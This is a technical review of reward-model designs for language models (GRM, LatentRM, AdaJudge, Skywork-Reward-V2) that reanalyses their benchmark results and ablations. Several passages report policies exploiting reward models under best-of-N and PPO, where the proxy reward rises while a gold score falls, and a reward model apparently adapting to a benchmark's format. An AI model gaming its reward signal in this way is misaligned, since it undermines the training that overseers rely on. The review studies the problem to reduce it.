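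### Keeping the language-model head

The generalizable reward model (GRM) is an attempt to let the hidden states change while limiting the damage. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the output layer that predicts the next token, which reward models normally discard, and place the reward head beside it. Both use the same hidden states, and training minimises

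L = (1 − α)L_reward + αL_reg.

L_reward is the Bradley-Terry loss. L_reg is a text-generation loss, which keeps the hidden states useful for generating text as well as for scoring responses. After training, the reward head alone computes the score.

Yang and colleagues tried three versions of L_reg. One is the DPO loss, and another is the DPO loss without its reference model. The third, which they adopted, encourages the model to generate the preferred response:

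L_reg = −log σ(β log π(y⁺ | x)),

where π(y⁺ | x) is the probability that the language-model head gives to that response and β is 0.1. For a long response this is almost the same as ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers, scaled down by β. With 300 tokens and an average log-probability of −1 per token, L_reg is about 30. The default α of 0.01 turns that into 0.3, compared with 0.69 for the reward loss on a pair that the model can't yet rank. The regulariser therefore has more influence than its weight of 1% suggests.

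The generation loss also applies at every position from which the model predicts a token of the preferred response, so it directly constrains hidden states that the reward loss affects only through attention.

The paper motivates the loss by starting from an objective in which a reward model is trained against a language model that is trained to exploit it. Under certain assumptions, this objective reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss plus a DPO term and a term for generating the preferred responses. The derivation assumes that the reward function determines the language model. This isn't true in GRM, where the language model has its own head, so the derivation suggests the form of the loss but doesn't prove that GRM resists exploitation.

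### Frozen, fine-tuned and regularised

Yang and colleagues trained reward models from gemma-2B-it, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, on different amounts of Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference pairs. They tested them on held-out pairs from the same collection and on two out-of-distribution sets: HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and human judgements of answers to MT-Bench questions. These are accuracies in percent:

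| Training pairs | Backbone | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Fine-tuned | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | Fine-tuned with GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Fine-tuned | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Fine-tuned with GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
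| 400,000 | Fine-tuned | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Fine-tuned with GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

The evidence for feature distortion comes from the results for 8,000 training pairs. Plain fine-tuning scored 3.9 points higher on familiar data than freezing the backbone did, but 3.7 points lower on HHH-Alignment. Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in images. Yang and colleagues describe the frozen model as better out of distribution at this size, but the fine-tuned model was 0.1 points ahead on MT-Bench. The frozen model's lead on HHH-Alignment isn't overwhelming either, since its score there varied by 2.4 points between training sizes.

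With 40,000 pairs or more, fine-tuning beat freezing on all three sets. With fifty times as much data, the frozen model's accuracy on Unified-Feedback rose by only 1.6 points, while the fine-tuned model's rose by 6.0. This suggests that the frozen hidden states, rather than the number of labels, limited the frozen model. The learning rate may also have limited it, because all the models used 0.00001, which may be too low for a new head on a frozen backbone.

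GRM did best on every benchmark at every training size, except on MT-Bench with 400,000 pairs. With 8,000 pairs, it roughly matched plain fine-tuning on 40,000. Its lead over plain fine-tuning on Unified-Feedback shrank from 2.9 to 1.1 points as the training data grew, but its lead on HHH-Alignment stayed between 6.4 and 8.4 points. The closest alternative was an average of three separately trained reward models. With 400,000 pairs, it reached 76.8% on HHH-Alignment and slightly beat GRM on MT-Bench, with 73.7%.

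The rows differ in their heads as well as in their treatment of the backbone. The fine-tuned baseline has a linear head, the frozen model has a nonlinear one, and GRM's head has two layers with a ReLU between them. Some of the frozen model's accuracy may therefore come from its more flexible head, which would make plain fine-tuning look worse by comparison.

Tests on RewardBench include a version of GRM with a linear head, so the comparison with the baseline there isolates the regulariser better. The scores are averages over the four main sections:

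| Backbone and training pairs | Fine-tuned, linear head | GRM, linear head | GRM, two-layer head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.5 | 69.5 | 66.8 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2 | 71.5 | 70.8 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 68.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 76.3 | 79.5 | 77.6 |

GRM's advantage therefore doesn't come from the larger head. The 10-point gain for Mistral with 40,000 pairs needs some caution, because most of it comes from the reasoning section, where accuracy rose from 57.9% to 82.5%. Scores on that section were unstable in this setting. Two other variations on the Bradley-Terry loss gave 43.6% and 79.7%, and the second didn't involve text generation.

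Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned every weight of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the data used to train FsfairX, the reward model that supplied ArmoRM's backbone. The resulting GRM averaged 87.0% across RewardBench's four main sections, compared with 84.7% for FsfairX and 90.8% for ArmoRM. ArmoRM used a frozen backbone, but it was also trained on ratings and additional preference data, so its higher score doesn't show that training the backbone and head in sequence is better.

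It is less certain why GRM works. The generation loss may protect the pretrained features, as intended, or it may teach the backbone more about the preferred responses. The gains on familiar data fit the second explanation at least as well as the first. These comparisons lack two baselines that would help distinguish the explanations. One would use a penalty that only keeps the hidden states near their original values, and the other would train the head first.

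### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning

Yang and colleagues tested how the reward models performed in use by taking a second reward model, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on all of Unified-Feedback, as the "gold" standard. They relabelled 20,000 pairs with it, trained the competing reward models on those labels, and checked whether the responses these models scored highly also scored well under the gold model.

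In the best-of-N test, gemma-2B-it generated up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Among reward models built on Mistral 7B, the responses chosen by GRM reached an average gold score of 1.5, from a starting point of 0, while those chosen by the ordinary reward model reached 0.5. For some baselines, the gold score levelled off or fell once N exceeded roughly 150, even though their own scores for the chosen responses kept rising.

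The problem was more pronounced when the researchers trained gemma-2B-it with proximal policy optimization. With the baseline reward models, the gold score began to fall early in training while the reward being optimised went up, whereas with GRM both rose. These runs left out the common penalty for moving away from the original language model, so they are a harsher test than usual practice. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the preference labels at random, the gold score with GRM still rose above 1.0 and did not decline markedly.

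The gold standard is a fine-tuned Mistral model, so it may share errors with the reward models built on the same backbone. A higher gold score also doesn't guarantee that people would prefer the responses. The experiments are better evidence that GRM stays close to the gold model, which produced its labels, than that it captures human preferences.

### Freezing with very few labels

In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) varied the number of labels at a much smaller scale, using a simulated robot arm that carries objects near a stove, a laptop and a person. They first trained small networks to represent such situations, then learned new reward functions on top of these networks from simulated preferences, with the representation either frozen or fine-tuned.

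Their own method learns what they call calibrated features. Each one adjusts a quantity, such as the distance to the stove, according to how much it matters in the situation. For instance, the distance should make no difference when the stove is off. Each training question is about one quantity, such as in which of two situations the robot better respects the distance to the stove.

Calibrated features worked best frozen, especially with few preferences. The comparison method, which had learned one shared representation from several reward functions, did about equally well frozen and fine-tuned with 5 to 10 preferences per new reward, though freezing was sometimes slightly better. With more preferences, it did better fine-tuned.

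The number of labels is therefore only part of the explanation. Fine-tuning also has little to add when the features already capture what the new reward depends on, and Forsey-Smerek and colleagues simulated rewards that were exact weighted sums of the quantities their features were meant to capture. The shared representation fit less closely and benefited from fine-tuning once there were enough labels. GRM's frozen baseline resembles the shared representation, except that its backbone is a language model and "few" labels means thousands of pairs.

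### One objective for reasoning and scoring

Newer reward models often write out an evaluation before giving a score, which adds another part to train. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training such a model. In both, a language model called the generator reads a prompt with all its candidate responses, sets out criteria, evaluates each response and writes a score for it. A second model, which starts as a copy of the generator with a new head, reads all of this. Its head computes each response's final score from the hidden state just before the generator's written score for that response.

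In the multitask version, the generator and the scoring model have separate objectives. The generator gets a reward when the scores it writes rank the responses correctly, and the scoring model trains on an extension of the Bradley-Terry loss to rankings. The end-to-end version, LatentRM, keeps the scoring model's loss but changes the generator's reward to log p(y | x, z), where p is the probability that the scoring model assigns to the correct ranking y given the input x and the evaluation z.

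Suppose the generator writes two evaluations of the same pair of responses, and both rank the better response first. In the multitask version, both evaluations get the same reward, so training on this pair favours neither. In LatentRM, if the scoring model gives the correct order a probability of 0.8 after reading one evaluation and 0.5 after reading the other, the rewards are −0.22 and −0.69. Training subtracts their average, which leaves +0.24 and −0.24, so evaluations like the first become more likely.

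Both versions train the two parts at the same time. The experiment therefore compares a shared objective with separate ones, and doesn't test joint against sequential training. Lee and colleagues built all the models from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and trained them on the same 43,201 examples. PPE Correctness, the second benchmark here, consists of questions whose answers can be checked. The figures are accuracies in percent:

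| Reward model | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring model without written evaluation | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| Generator's written scores | 81.3 | 64.0 |
| Both parts, separate objectives | 81.7 | 71.9 |
| Both parts, shared objective (LatentRM) | 82.8 | 72.1 |

The shared objective added 1.1 points on one benchmark and 0.2 on the other. Each model was trained only once, and chance could produce differences this small. The setup also lists a small penalty for drifting from the original generator, but only for the baselines, so the last two rows may differ in more than the objective.

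Adding a written evaluation to the scoring model made a much larger difference, 6 to 7 points. That figure reflects two changes, because the model without the evaluation scored each response separately, while the others were given all the candidates at once. The model without the evaluation was still the best of the four on some kinds of data, and was well ahead at ranking responses in the held-out safety data and at judging whether answers followed instructions in PPE Correctness.

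Lee and colleagues then used the reward models to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 100 steps. In comparisons corrected for length, the language model trained with LatentRM beat the one trained with the plain scoring model 58.5% of the time, but beat the one trained with the multitask version only 52.0% of the time. With 200 prompts from each of five datasets, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so the second result could reflect no real difference. The multitask version did better on the safety and adversarial prompts. The researchers suggest that LatentRM concentrated on general conversation and mathematics because those made up 70% of the training data.

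## Adapting the representation and the pooling in one model: AdaJudge

GRM adapts the backbone but keeps an ordinary readout, while SWIFT learns a readout for a frozen backbone. AdaJudge, by Miao and colleagues, adapts both. It fine-tunes the backbone with LoRA, adds layers on top, and trains these together with a module that combines three pooling rules.

The argument for combining pooling rules is that the evidence for a verdict appears in different places in different tasks. In one of the paper's examples, a maths solution ends with a wrong answer, which last-token pooling should detect more easily than an average over mostly correct steps. In another, a response contains unsafe content but ends with "don't recommend", so an average might detect harm that a model relying on the ending could miss.

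### Extra layers with a depth gate

The backbone first computes its usual final-layer hidden states H⁽⁰⁾, one vector per token. AdaJudge passes them through K small transformer blocks, each of which works on the output of the one before:

H⁽ᵏ⁾ = Tₖ(H⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾), for k = 1 to K.

K is 2 for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct and 3 for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, the three language models that served as backbones. A depth gate then sets how much each block's output counts. It averages H⁽⁰⁾ over the sequence, applies a linear map and turns the results into K weights with a softmax. The refined hidden states are

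H̃ = α₁H⁽¹⁾ + … + α_K H⁽ᴷ⁾.

If the three blocks output the vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1) for a token, and the gate's weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the token's refined vector is (1.5, 0.8). All tokens in a text share the same weights.

Miao and colleagues intend the gate to rely on the first blocks for easy comparisons and on the later ones for hard comparisons. The gate saves no computation, because every block runs for every comparison. The sum leaves out H⁽⁰⁾, so it includes only representations that have passed through at least one block.

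LoRA adapts the backbone as well, so removing the blocks tests whether they add anything to LoRA, not whether adaptation helps at all.

### Three scores and a router

AdaJudge computes four vectors from the refined hidden states:

- z_L is the vector of the response's last token.
- z_M is the mean over the response's tokens.
- z_A is an attention-weighted average over the prompt and the response.
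- z_P is the mean over the prompt's tokens.

The first three each go to their own small nonlinear head, which returns a score: s_L, s_M or s_A. A router reads all four vectors, joined end to end, and produces three weights with a softmax. The reward is

r = π_L s_L + π_M s_M + π_A s_A.

Suppose response A solves a problem correctly and response B contains a wrong step that only attention pooling picks up. If the router's raw outputs are 0, 0 and 1.1 for both responses, the softmax turns them into weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

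| | Last token | Mean | Attention | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | |
| Score of A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.16 |
| Score of B | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.10 |

If all the weight were on the last token, A would lead by only 0.2. The router widens the lead to 1.26 by giving more weight to the branch that detected the error.

The two responses can get different weights, though. Miao and colleagues describe the router as conditioned on the prompt, but three of its four inputs depend on the response. ArmoRM's gate takes only the prompt as input, so it gives both responses the same weights. In AdaJudge, a response can win even if it scores lower on all three branches. If A's scores are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4 with the weights above, its reward is 0.56. If B's scores are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 but the router gives it weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, its reward is 0.70.

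This can happen because nothing puts the three heads' scores on a common scale. If the last-token head tends to return higher scores than the attention head, shifting weight to it raises a response's reward. The router can then act as a fourth scorer, because its choice of weights can favor some responses over others.

### What the loss rewards

The training loss is a modified Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty on the router:

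L = −w(1 − p)^γ log p + λ max(0, η − E(π))², with p = σ((r⁺ − r⁻)/τ).

The weight w is the square root of how strongly the annotators preferred the response, so a preference of strength 3 counts 1.73 times as much as one of strength 1. The temperature τ shrinks score differences slightly. The factor (1 − p)^γ, taken from a method called focal loss, reduces the influence of pairs that the model already ranks correctly. With γ = 0.9, the value used for Qwen3-4B, a pair at p = 0.9 has a loss of 0.013 instead of 0.105. A misranked pair at p = 0.1 keeps most of its loss, 2.09 instead of 2.30.

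The second term keeps the router from relying on a single branch. Each branch receives a training signal in proportion to its weight, so one that starts with little weight learns slowly and remains of little use to the router. The entropy of the weights, E(π) = −Σ π log π, is 0 when one branch has all the weight and 1.10 when all three have equal weight. The term penalizes entropy below a target η, which is 0.7 for Qwen3-4B and Phi-3.5 and 0.65 for Qwen3-8B.

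The penalty is mild. One branch can take about 77% of the weight before the entropy drops below 0.7, if the other two share the rest equally. The router can also give one branch zero weight with almost no penalty, since weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have an entropy of 0.69. Even complete collapse onto a single branch adds only 0.005 to the loss with λ = 0.01, compared with a loss of about 0.37 for an undecided pair.

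Nothing in the loss discourages the router from judging responses itself. If ℓ_v is the router's raw output for branch v, its effect on the reward is

∂r/∂ℓ_v = π_v(s_v − r).

For the preferred response, training moves weight towards branches that score above the response's reward, and for the rejected response, towards branches that score below it. In the first example, both updates move weight towards the attention branch, which separates the two responses best. In the second, the update for A moves weight towards the last-token branch and the update for B towards the attention branch, although the two responses differ by the same 0.1 on every branch. Any difference in weights that raises the preferred response's lead lowers the loss, whether or not it reflects where the evidence is.

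### Results on three backbones

Miao and colleagues trained on about 40,500 pairs from HelpSteer3, a collection of real prompts with human preferences. Their baselines use the same backbones, data and loss, but replace AdaJudge's additions with a single pooling rule and a nonlinear head. The table shows accuracy in percent. The first six columns of numbers come from RM-Bench. One of them, "Hard", covers comparisons where the worse response has the more elaborate style.

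| Backbone | Readout | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Overall | Hard | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | Last token | 37.4 | 28.4 | 44.3 | 27.5 | 34.4 | 38.1 | 43.1 |
| Phi-3.5 | Mean | 54.9 | 53.8 | 52.1 | 78.8 | 59.9 | 26.1 | 53.1 |
| Phi-3.5 | AdaJudge | 58.6 | 55.9 | 54.3 | 77.0 | 61.5 | 26.5 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Last token | 61.5 | 60.6 | 67.6 | 80.8 | 67.6 | 35.0 | 62.3 |
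| Qwen3-4B | Mean | 62.8 | 61.0 | 68.0 | 85.8 | 69.4 | 41.4 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | AdaJudge | 68.3 | 68.9 | 61.6 | 84.5 | 70.8 | 43.7 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Last token | 63.0 | 66.6 | 59.5 | 79.9 | 67.3 | 34.8 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Mean | 60.6 | 66.0 | 60.0 | 82.6 | 67.3 | 43.6 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | AdaJudge | 66.9 | 68.0 | 61.9 | 87.5 | 71.1 | 43.0 | 66.0 |

AdaJudge has the best overall score in all six comparisons. It leads the better baseline by 1.6, 1.4 and 3.8 points on RM-Bench, and by 15, 7 and 9 questions out of 350 on JudgeBench. The 3.8-point lead, for Qwen3-8B, is the most convincing result, because it is well above the benchmark's standard error of at most 1.5 points and AdaJudge beat both baselines in all four domains. The other leads are small, and they count as evidence mainly because they all favor AdaJudge. Each score appears to come from one training run, and the paper doesn't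 report how scores vary across seeds.

With Qwen3-4B, AdaJudge also fell 6.4 points behind mean pooling on RM-Bench's code questions and got 57 of JudgeBench's 98 reasoning pairs right, against 64 for mean pooling. With Qwen3-8B, it was slightly behind mean pooling on hard comparisons. All the versions scored below 50% on hard comparisons, so they still tend to choose the more elaborate response when it is the worse one. The four older public reward models listed in the paper for reference scored between 46.6% and 53.0% on these comparisons. AdaJudge's overall lead over the best of the four was 0.6 points on RM-Bench and six questions on JudgeBench, which could easily be due to chance.

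The mean baseline is weaker than it had to be because it averages all tokens, including the prompt's, while AdaJudge's own mean covers only the response. Including the prompt shrinks the difference that the head has to detect, as in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues. Some of AdaJudge's advantage may therefore come from excluding the prompt, which requires no router or extra layers.

The last-token result for Phi-3.5 looks like a fault, because the model scored 34.4% where guessing would give 50%. Miao and colleagues call the result near-random and suggest that compressing a whole text into one token makes the training of small models unstable, but Qwen3-4B, a model of similar size, did not show this problem. If Phi-3.5 produced no ties, reversing the sign of its scores would give 65.6%, more than AdaJudge reached with the same backbone. Alternatively, many pairs may have received identical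 scores, and the evaluation may have counted ties as errors. Until the cause is known, the 27-point gap to AdaJudge is weak evidence about pooling.

AdaJudge also takes more time and memory to train. On one graphics card, training Qwen3-8B with AdaJudge took 10.8 hours and 33.0 gigabytes of memory, compared with 7.5 hours and 24.5 gigabytes with last-token pooling. For Phi-3.5, the training time more than doubled.

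### Removing one part at a time

The ablations, all on Qwen3-4B, keep one of AdaJudge's two parts and remove or replace the other. Combined with the baselines, they fill all but one cell of a grid. Each cell gives the overall score on RM-Bench and then on JudgeBench:

| Readout | Without extra blocks | With extra blocks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 67.6 / 62.3 | 69.2 / 65.1 | +1.6 / +2.8 |
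| Mean | 69.4 / 64.0 | 67.4 / 64.3 | −2.0 / +0.3 |
| Attention | – | 69.5 / 65.1 | – |
| Router | 69.8 / 62.6 | 70.8 / 66.0 | +1.0 / +3.4 |

With the extra blocks in place, the router beats attention pooling, the best single rule, by 1.3 points on RM-Bench and three questions on JudgeBench. Its lead is larger on RM-Bench's hard comparisons (43.7% against 38.7%), but the router is 1.1 points behind on the easy ones.

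Miao and colleagues say that the extra blocks help most with reasoning-heavy questions, because JudgeBench accuracy rose by 5.4 points in mathematics (three questions) and 4.8 in coding (two questions). The model with the blocks got twelve more questions right overall, but that includes nine more in general knowledge and two fewer in reasoning. The one-point gain on RM-Bench comes entirely from chat, the smallest domain with 129 prompts, where accuracy rose from 63.7% to 68.3%. The other three domains changed by 0.2 points each.

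The comparison in the right-hand column depends on how the versions with fixed rules were trained. The paper says that the refined representations stay fixed while only the readout varies. This could mean that the researchers froze the finished blocks and fitted new heads, which would put the fixed rules at a disadvantage because the features would have adapted to the router. It could also mean that they trained each version from the start with the same kind of blocks. Each rule would then shape its own features, so the cells in a column would differ in representation as well as readout.

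The reported training times and memory use support the second reading. On Qwen3-4B, the version with only the refinement stage took 7.2 hours and 17.6 gigabytes, compared with 5.4 hours and 14.9 gigabytes for the plain last-token model. Fitting a head to frozen features should take much less of both. So the last-token model, the refinement-only version and the pooling-only version appear to be separately trained models, not steps in a sequence.

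The grid lacks two controls. The first would give the baselines as many extra parameters as AdaJudge has, for example through a higher LoRA rank or ordinary layers without a gate. Without this control, the gain from the blocks could come from the extra parameters, and the depth gate may contribute nothing. The second would keep all three heads but combine them with constant weights. The comparison with a single rule changes the number of heads as well as adding the router, so it can't isolate the effect of choosing weights for each response.

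### Do the two parts need each other?

In the grid, routing seems to help only on refined features. Without the extra blocks, replacing the mean with the router gains 0.4 points on RM-Bench and loses 1.4 on JudgeBench. With the blocks, it gains 3.4 and 1.7 points, respectively. If that held up, it would support adapting the representation and the pooling together, since a developer who tested the router alone would have discarded it. Miao and colleagues report the numbers in separate tables and do not make this calculation.

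The pattern depends on which fixed rule one starts from:

| Router instead of | Without extra blocks | With extra blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | +0.4 / −1.4 | +3.4 / +1.7 |
| Last token | +2.2 / +0.3 | +1.6 / +0.9 |

The router improves on last-token pooling by about as much without the blocks as with them. Its gain appears to depend on the blocks only when it is compared with mean pooling, which scored lower on RM-Bench when the blocks were added. Most of that drop was in safety, where mean pooling fell from 85.8% to 77.0%, and in code, where it fell from 68.0% to 59.9%. A 7-point gain in mathematics offset part of the drop. The two versions of mean pooling may also average over different tokens, since the baseline includes the prompt and the version with blocks may use AdaJudge's average over the response alone.

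Chance could also plausibly explain the dependence, which is a difference between two differences and so contains the errors of four scores. On JudgeBench the dependence is 11 questions, or 3.1 points. Suppose each of the two gaps has a standard error of about 2.4 points, as in the first section's example of two models that disagree on 70 pairs. If the errors are independent, the difference between the gaps has a standard error of 3.4 points. On RM-Bench the dependence is 3.0 points, with a standard error of about 2 points if the errors of any two of the four scores have a correlation of 0.5. These standard errors don't include the variation between training runs.

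The scores by domain suggest that the baselines and the ablations differ in something besides the added components. The two plain Qwen3-4B models score about 61% in mathematics and 68% in code, while the five versions with blocks, a router or both score 65% to 69% in mathematics and 60% to 62% in code. The whole drop in code appears with either blocks or a router alone, although one would expect the two to have different effects. The plain Qwen3-8B models already resemble the Qwen3-4B versions with added components. Different training settings for the two sets of runs could explain this pattern, as could an unusual result in the baselines. Either way, the plain models in the left-hand column are an uncertain reference point for judging whether the parts depend on each other.

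The same scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that motivated the router, that the last token suits mathematics and the mean suits safety. Without the blocks, the mean does beat the last token on safety with both Qwen models, by 5.0 and 2.7 points, but the two fixed rules are within 0.6 points of each other on RM-Bench's mathematics. With the blocks, the mean instead leads in mathematics by 3.0 points and trails on safety by 7.7. Miao and colleagues attribute the mathematics result to the blocks spreading local evidence over the whole sequence, where an average can use it. This is plausible, and it would also mean that the best pooling rule for a task depends as much on the trained representation as on the task.

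### Looking inside the trained model

To test whether the blocks make hidden states better suited to judging, Miao and colleagues measured how closely the gradient of the score, ∇_z r, aligns with the difference between the two responses' pooled vectors, z⁺ − z⁻. They used the cosine of the angle between them, which was higher with the refined hidden states than with the backbone's in every domain.

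The comparison favours the refined states because the heads learned their scoring directions on those states, not on the original ones. Suppose the difference between two responses is (3, 4) before refinement and (5, 0) after it, and the head's direction is (1, 0). The cosine rises from 0.6 to 1. But the blocks have only rotated the difference without changing its length, so a head trained on the original states could use the direction (0.6, 0.8) and also reach a cosine of 1. A stronger test would freeze both sets of hidden states, fit a new head to each and compare the heads' accuracy on new pairs.

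The measure doesn't follow accuracy closely either. The cosine rose mainly for the mean and attention branches and stayed flat or fell for the last token. In the grid, however, adding the blocks improved accuracy for the last token on both benchmarks and lowered it for the mean on one of them. Both results can be correct, because the cosines come from the full model and the grid results come from separately trained models. Still, they show that a higher cosine for one branch doesn't guarantee a better reward model with that branch.

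The second analysis averages the router's weights by domain. The averages differed between domains, as the router's designers intended. Attention pooling received more weight on code and mathematics, mean pooling received more on safety, and the last token received little in every domain.

But a branch with a large weight may still contribute little to the ranking, because the branches' scores can have different ranges. If one branch's scores range from −10 to 10 and another's from −1 to 1, a weight of 0.1 on the first has as much influence on the ranking as a weight of 1 on the second. Miao and colleagues infer from the low weight on the last token that it is generally insufficient once the model can use other tokens. However, the last token alone, with refined features, scored 69.2% and 65.1%, within two points of the full model. On safety, the router gives more weight to the mean, which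 was the worst of the three rules when used alone with the blocks.

The averages also cover only the preferred responses, so they can't show whether the router gives rejected responses different weights. Without knowing that, one can't tell whether the router is only choosing a pooling rule or also scoring the responses' quality through its weights. This would be easy to check by recomputing every pair's scores with the same weights for both responses, such as the average of the two sets, and seeing how much accuracy changes. One could also retrain the router with z_P as its only input. If accuracy held up in both tests, the claim that the router adapts to the task would be much stronger.

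### Comparison with newer reward models

The public reward models in AdaJudge's comparison date from 2024. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models with the plain Bradley-Terry loss on 26 million preference pairs, more than 600 times as many as AdaJudge used. These models compute the score with the conventional linear layer on the last token, according to Zhilin Wang (2025) in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*.

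The researchers put their effort into the data. People first checked a small set of pairs using search engines and other tools. Language models then labelled more pairs after seeing similar examples that people had checked. The researchers focused on selecting the kinds of pair that the current reward model got wrong. After eight rounds, they used the resulting reward models to filter tens of millions more pairs without human help.

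Before comparing the results on JudgeBench, one has to put them on the same scale. Wang points out that the Skywork figures are averages of the four domain scores, whereas the official score counts every pair equally. AdaJudge's 66.0% is of the official kind. Averaging its domain scores instead gives about 70% for both Qwen backbones. The table uses domain averages throughout and adds two models by Lee and colleagues from the previous section, for which only RM-Bench results are available:

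| Reward model | Backbone | Training examples | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaJudge | Qwen3-4B | 40,500 | 70.8 | 70.3 |
| AdaJudge | Qwen3-8B | 40,500 | 71.1 | 70.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Qwen3-0.6B | 26 million | 74.4 | 67.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Qwen3-4B | 26 million | 81.6 | 69.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Qwen3-8B | 26 million | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Scoring model without written evaluation | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 43,201 | 75.7 | – |
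| LatentRM | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 43,201 | 82.8 | – |

The Skywork models' advantage of 26 million pairs shows clearly on RM-Bench. The versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters lead AdaJudge by about 11 points, around three times AdaJudge's largest gain over a working baseline, and even the version with 0.6 billion parameters is ahead of AdaJudge with 8 billion. The advantage hardly shows on JudgeBench, where AdaJudge with Qwen3-4B is level with the Skywork model of the same size and AdaJudge with Qwen3-8B is 3 points behind, not much more than one standard error.

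The amount of data doesn't fully explain the RM-Bench results. The scoring model by Lee and colleagues has an ordinary head, reads each response separately and was trained on about as many examples as AdaJudge, yet it scored 4.9 points higher. The backbones are related but not identical, so this is not a controlled comparison. The model's training data may matter more. Lee and colleagues mixed general, mathematical, scientific, safety and adversarial examples. They also removed the 40% of their initial pool whose rankings small networks could best predict from simple measurable properties of the text.

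That filter targets the weakness AdaJudge didn't fix. The scoring model reached 61.6% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, compared with 43.7% for AdaJudge with Qwen3-4B. If the training pairs reward an elaborate style, a more flexible readout can learn that preference just as well as a simple one. Changing the pairs pushes training toward other features.

The Skywork results also need caution, because the developers did not release the preference data, and Wang suspects that some of it overlaps with the benchmarks. JudgeBench's knowledge questions include an instruction to repeat the chosen letter five times, as in "KKKKK". This instruction has no bearing on which answer is right, so Wang removed it from the prompts and deleted the repeated letters from the responses. The accuracy of the strongest Skywork model, a Llama-3.1-8B version whose name refers to 40 million pairs, then fell from 80.5%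 to 66.9%, a loss of 21 of 154 questions. The four other Skywork models he tested fell by 4.6 to 5.9 points, including the Qwen3-8B version in the table, which fell from 69.5% to 63.6%. The larger drop suggests that the strongest model had adapted to this format, but as Wang says, it doesn't prove that the test questions were in the training data.

That same model ranks first on RM-Bench, with 96%, according to Wizwand, a site that collects published results. The site's best entry dated 2026 scores 87.1%. AdaJudge scores 71.1%, far below the current best, although it was trained on a small dataset with one graphics card. No independent group appears to have replicated AdaJudge or built on it.

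A high rank on one benchmark may not carry over to others. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared several reward models derived from Gemma-2-27B and found that the original, with its plain loss, had the best average over seven benchmarks. LDL-Reward, another Gemma-2-27B model, beat it by 3.4 points on RM-Bench but was 0.2 points behind on average. They caution that the comparison covers one family of models and doesn't rule out gains from other design changes. AdaJudge's gain on RM-Bench is of similar size, but Miao and colleagues tested it on only one other benchmark and didn't use it for best-of-N or reinforcement learning. It is therefore unknown whether the router would help in those uses or give a language model new ways to raise its score.
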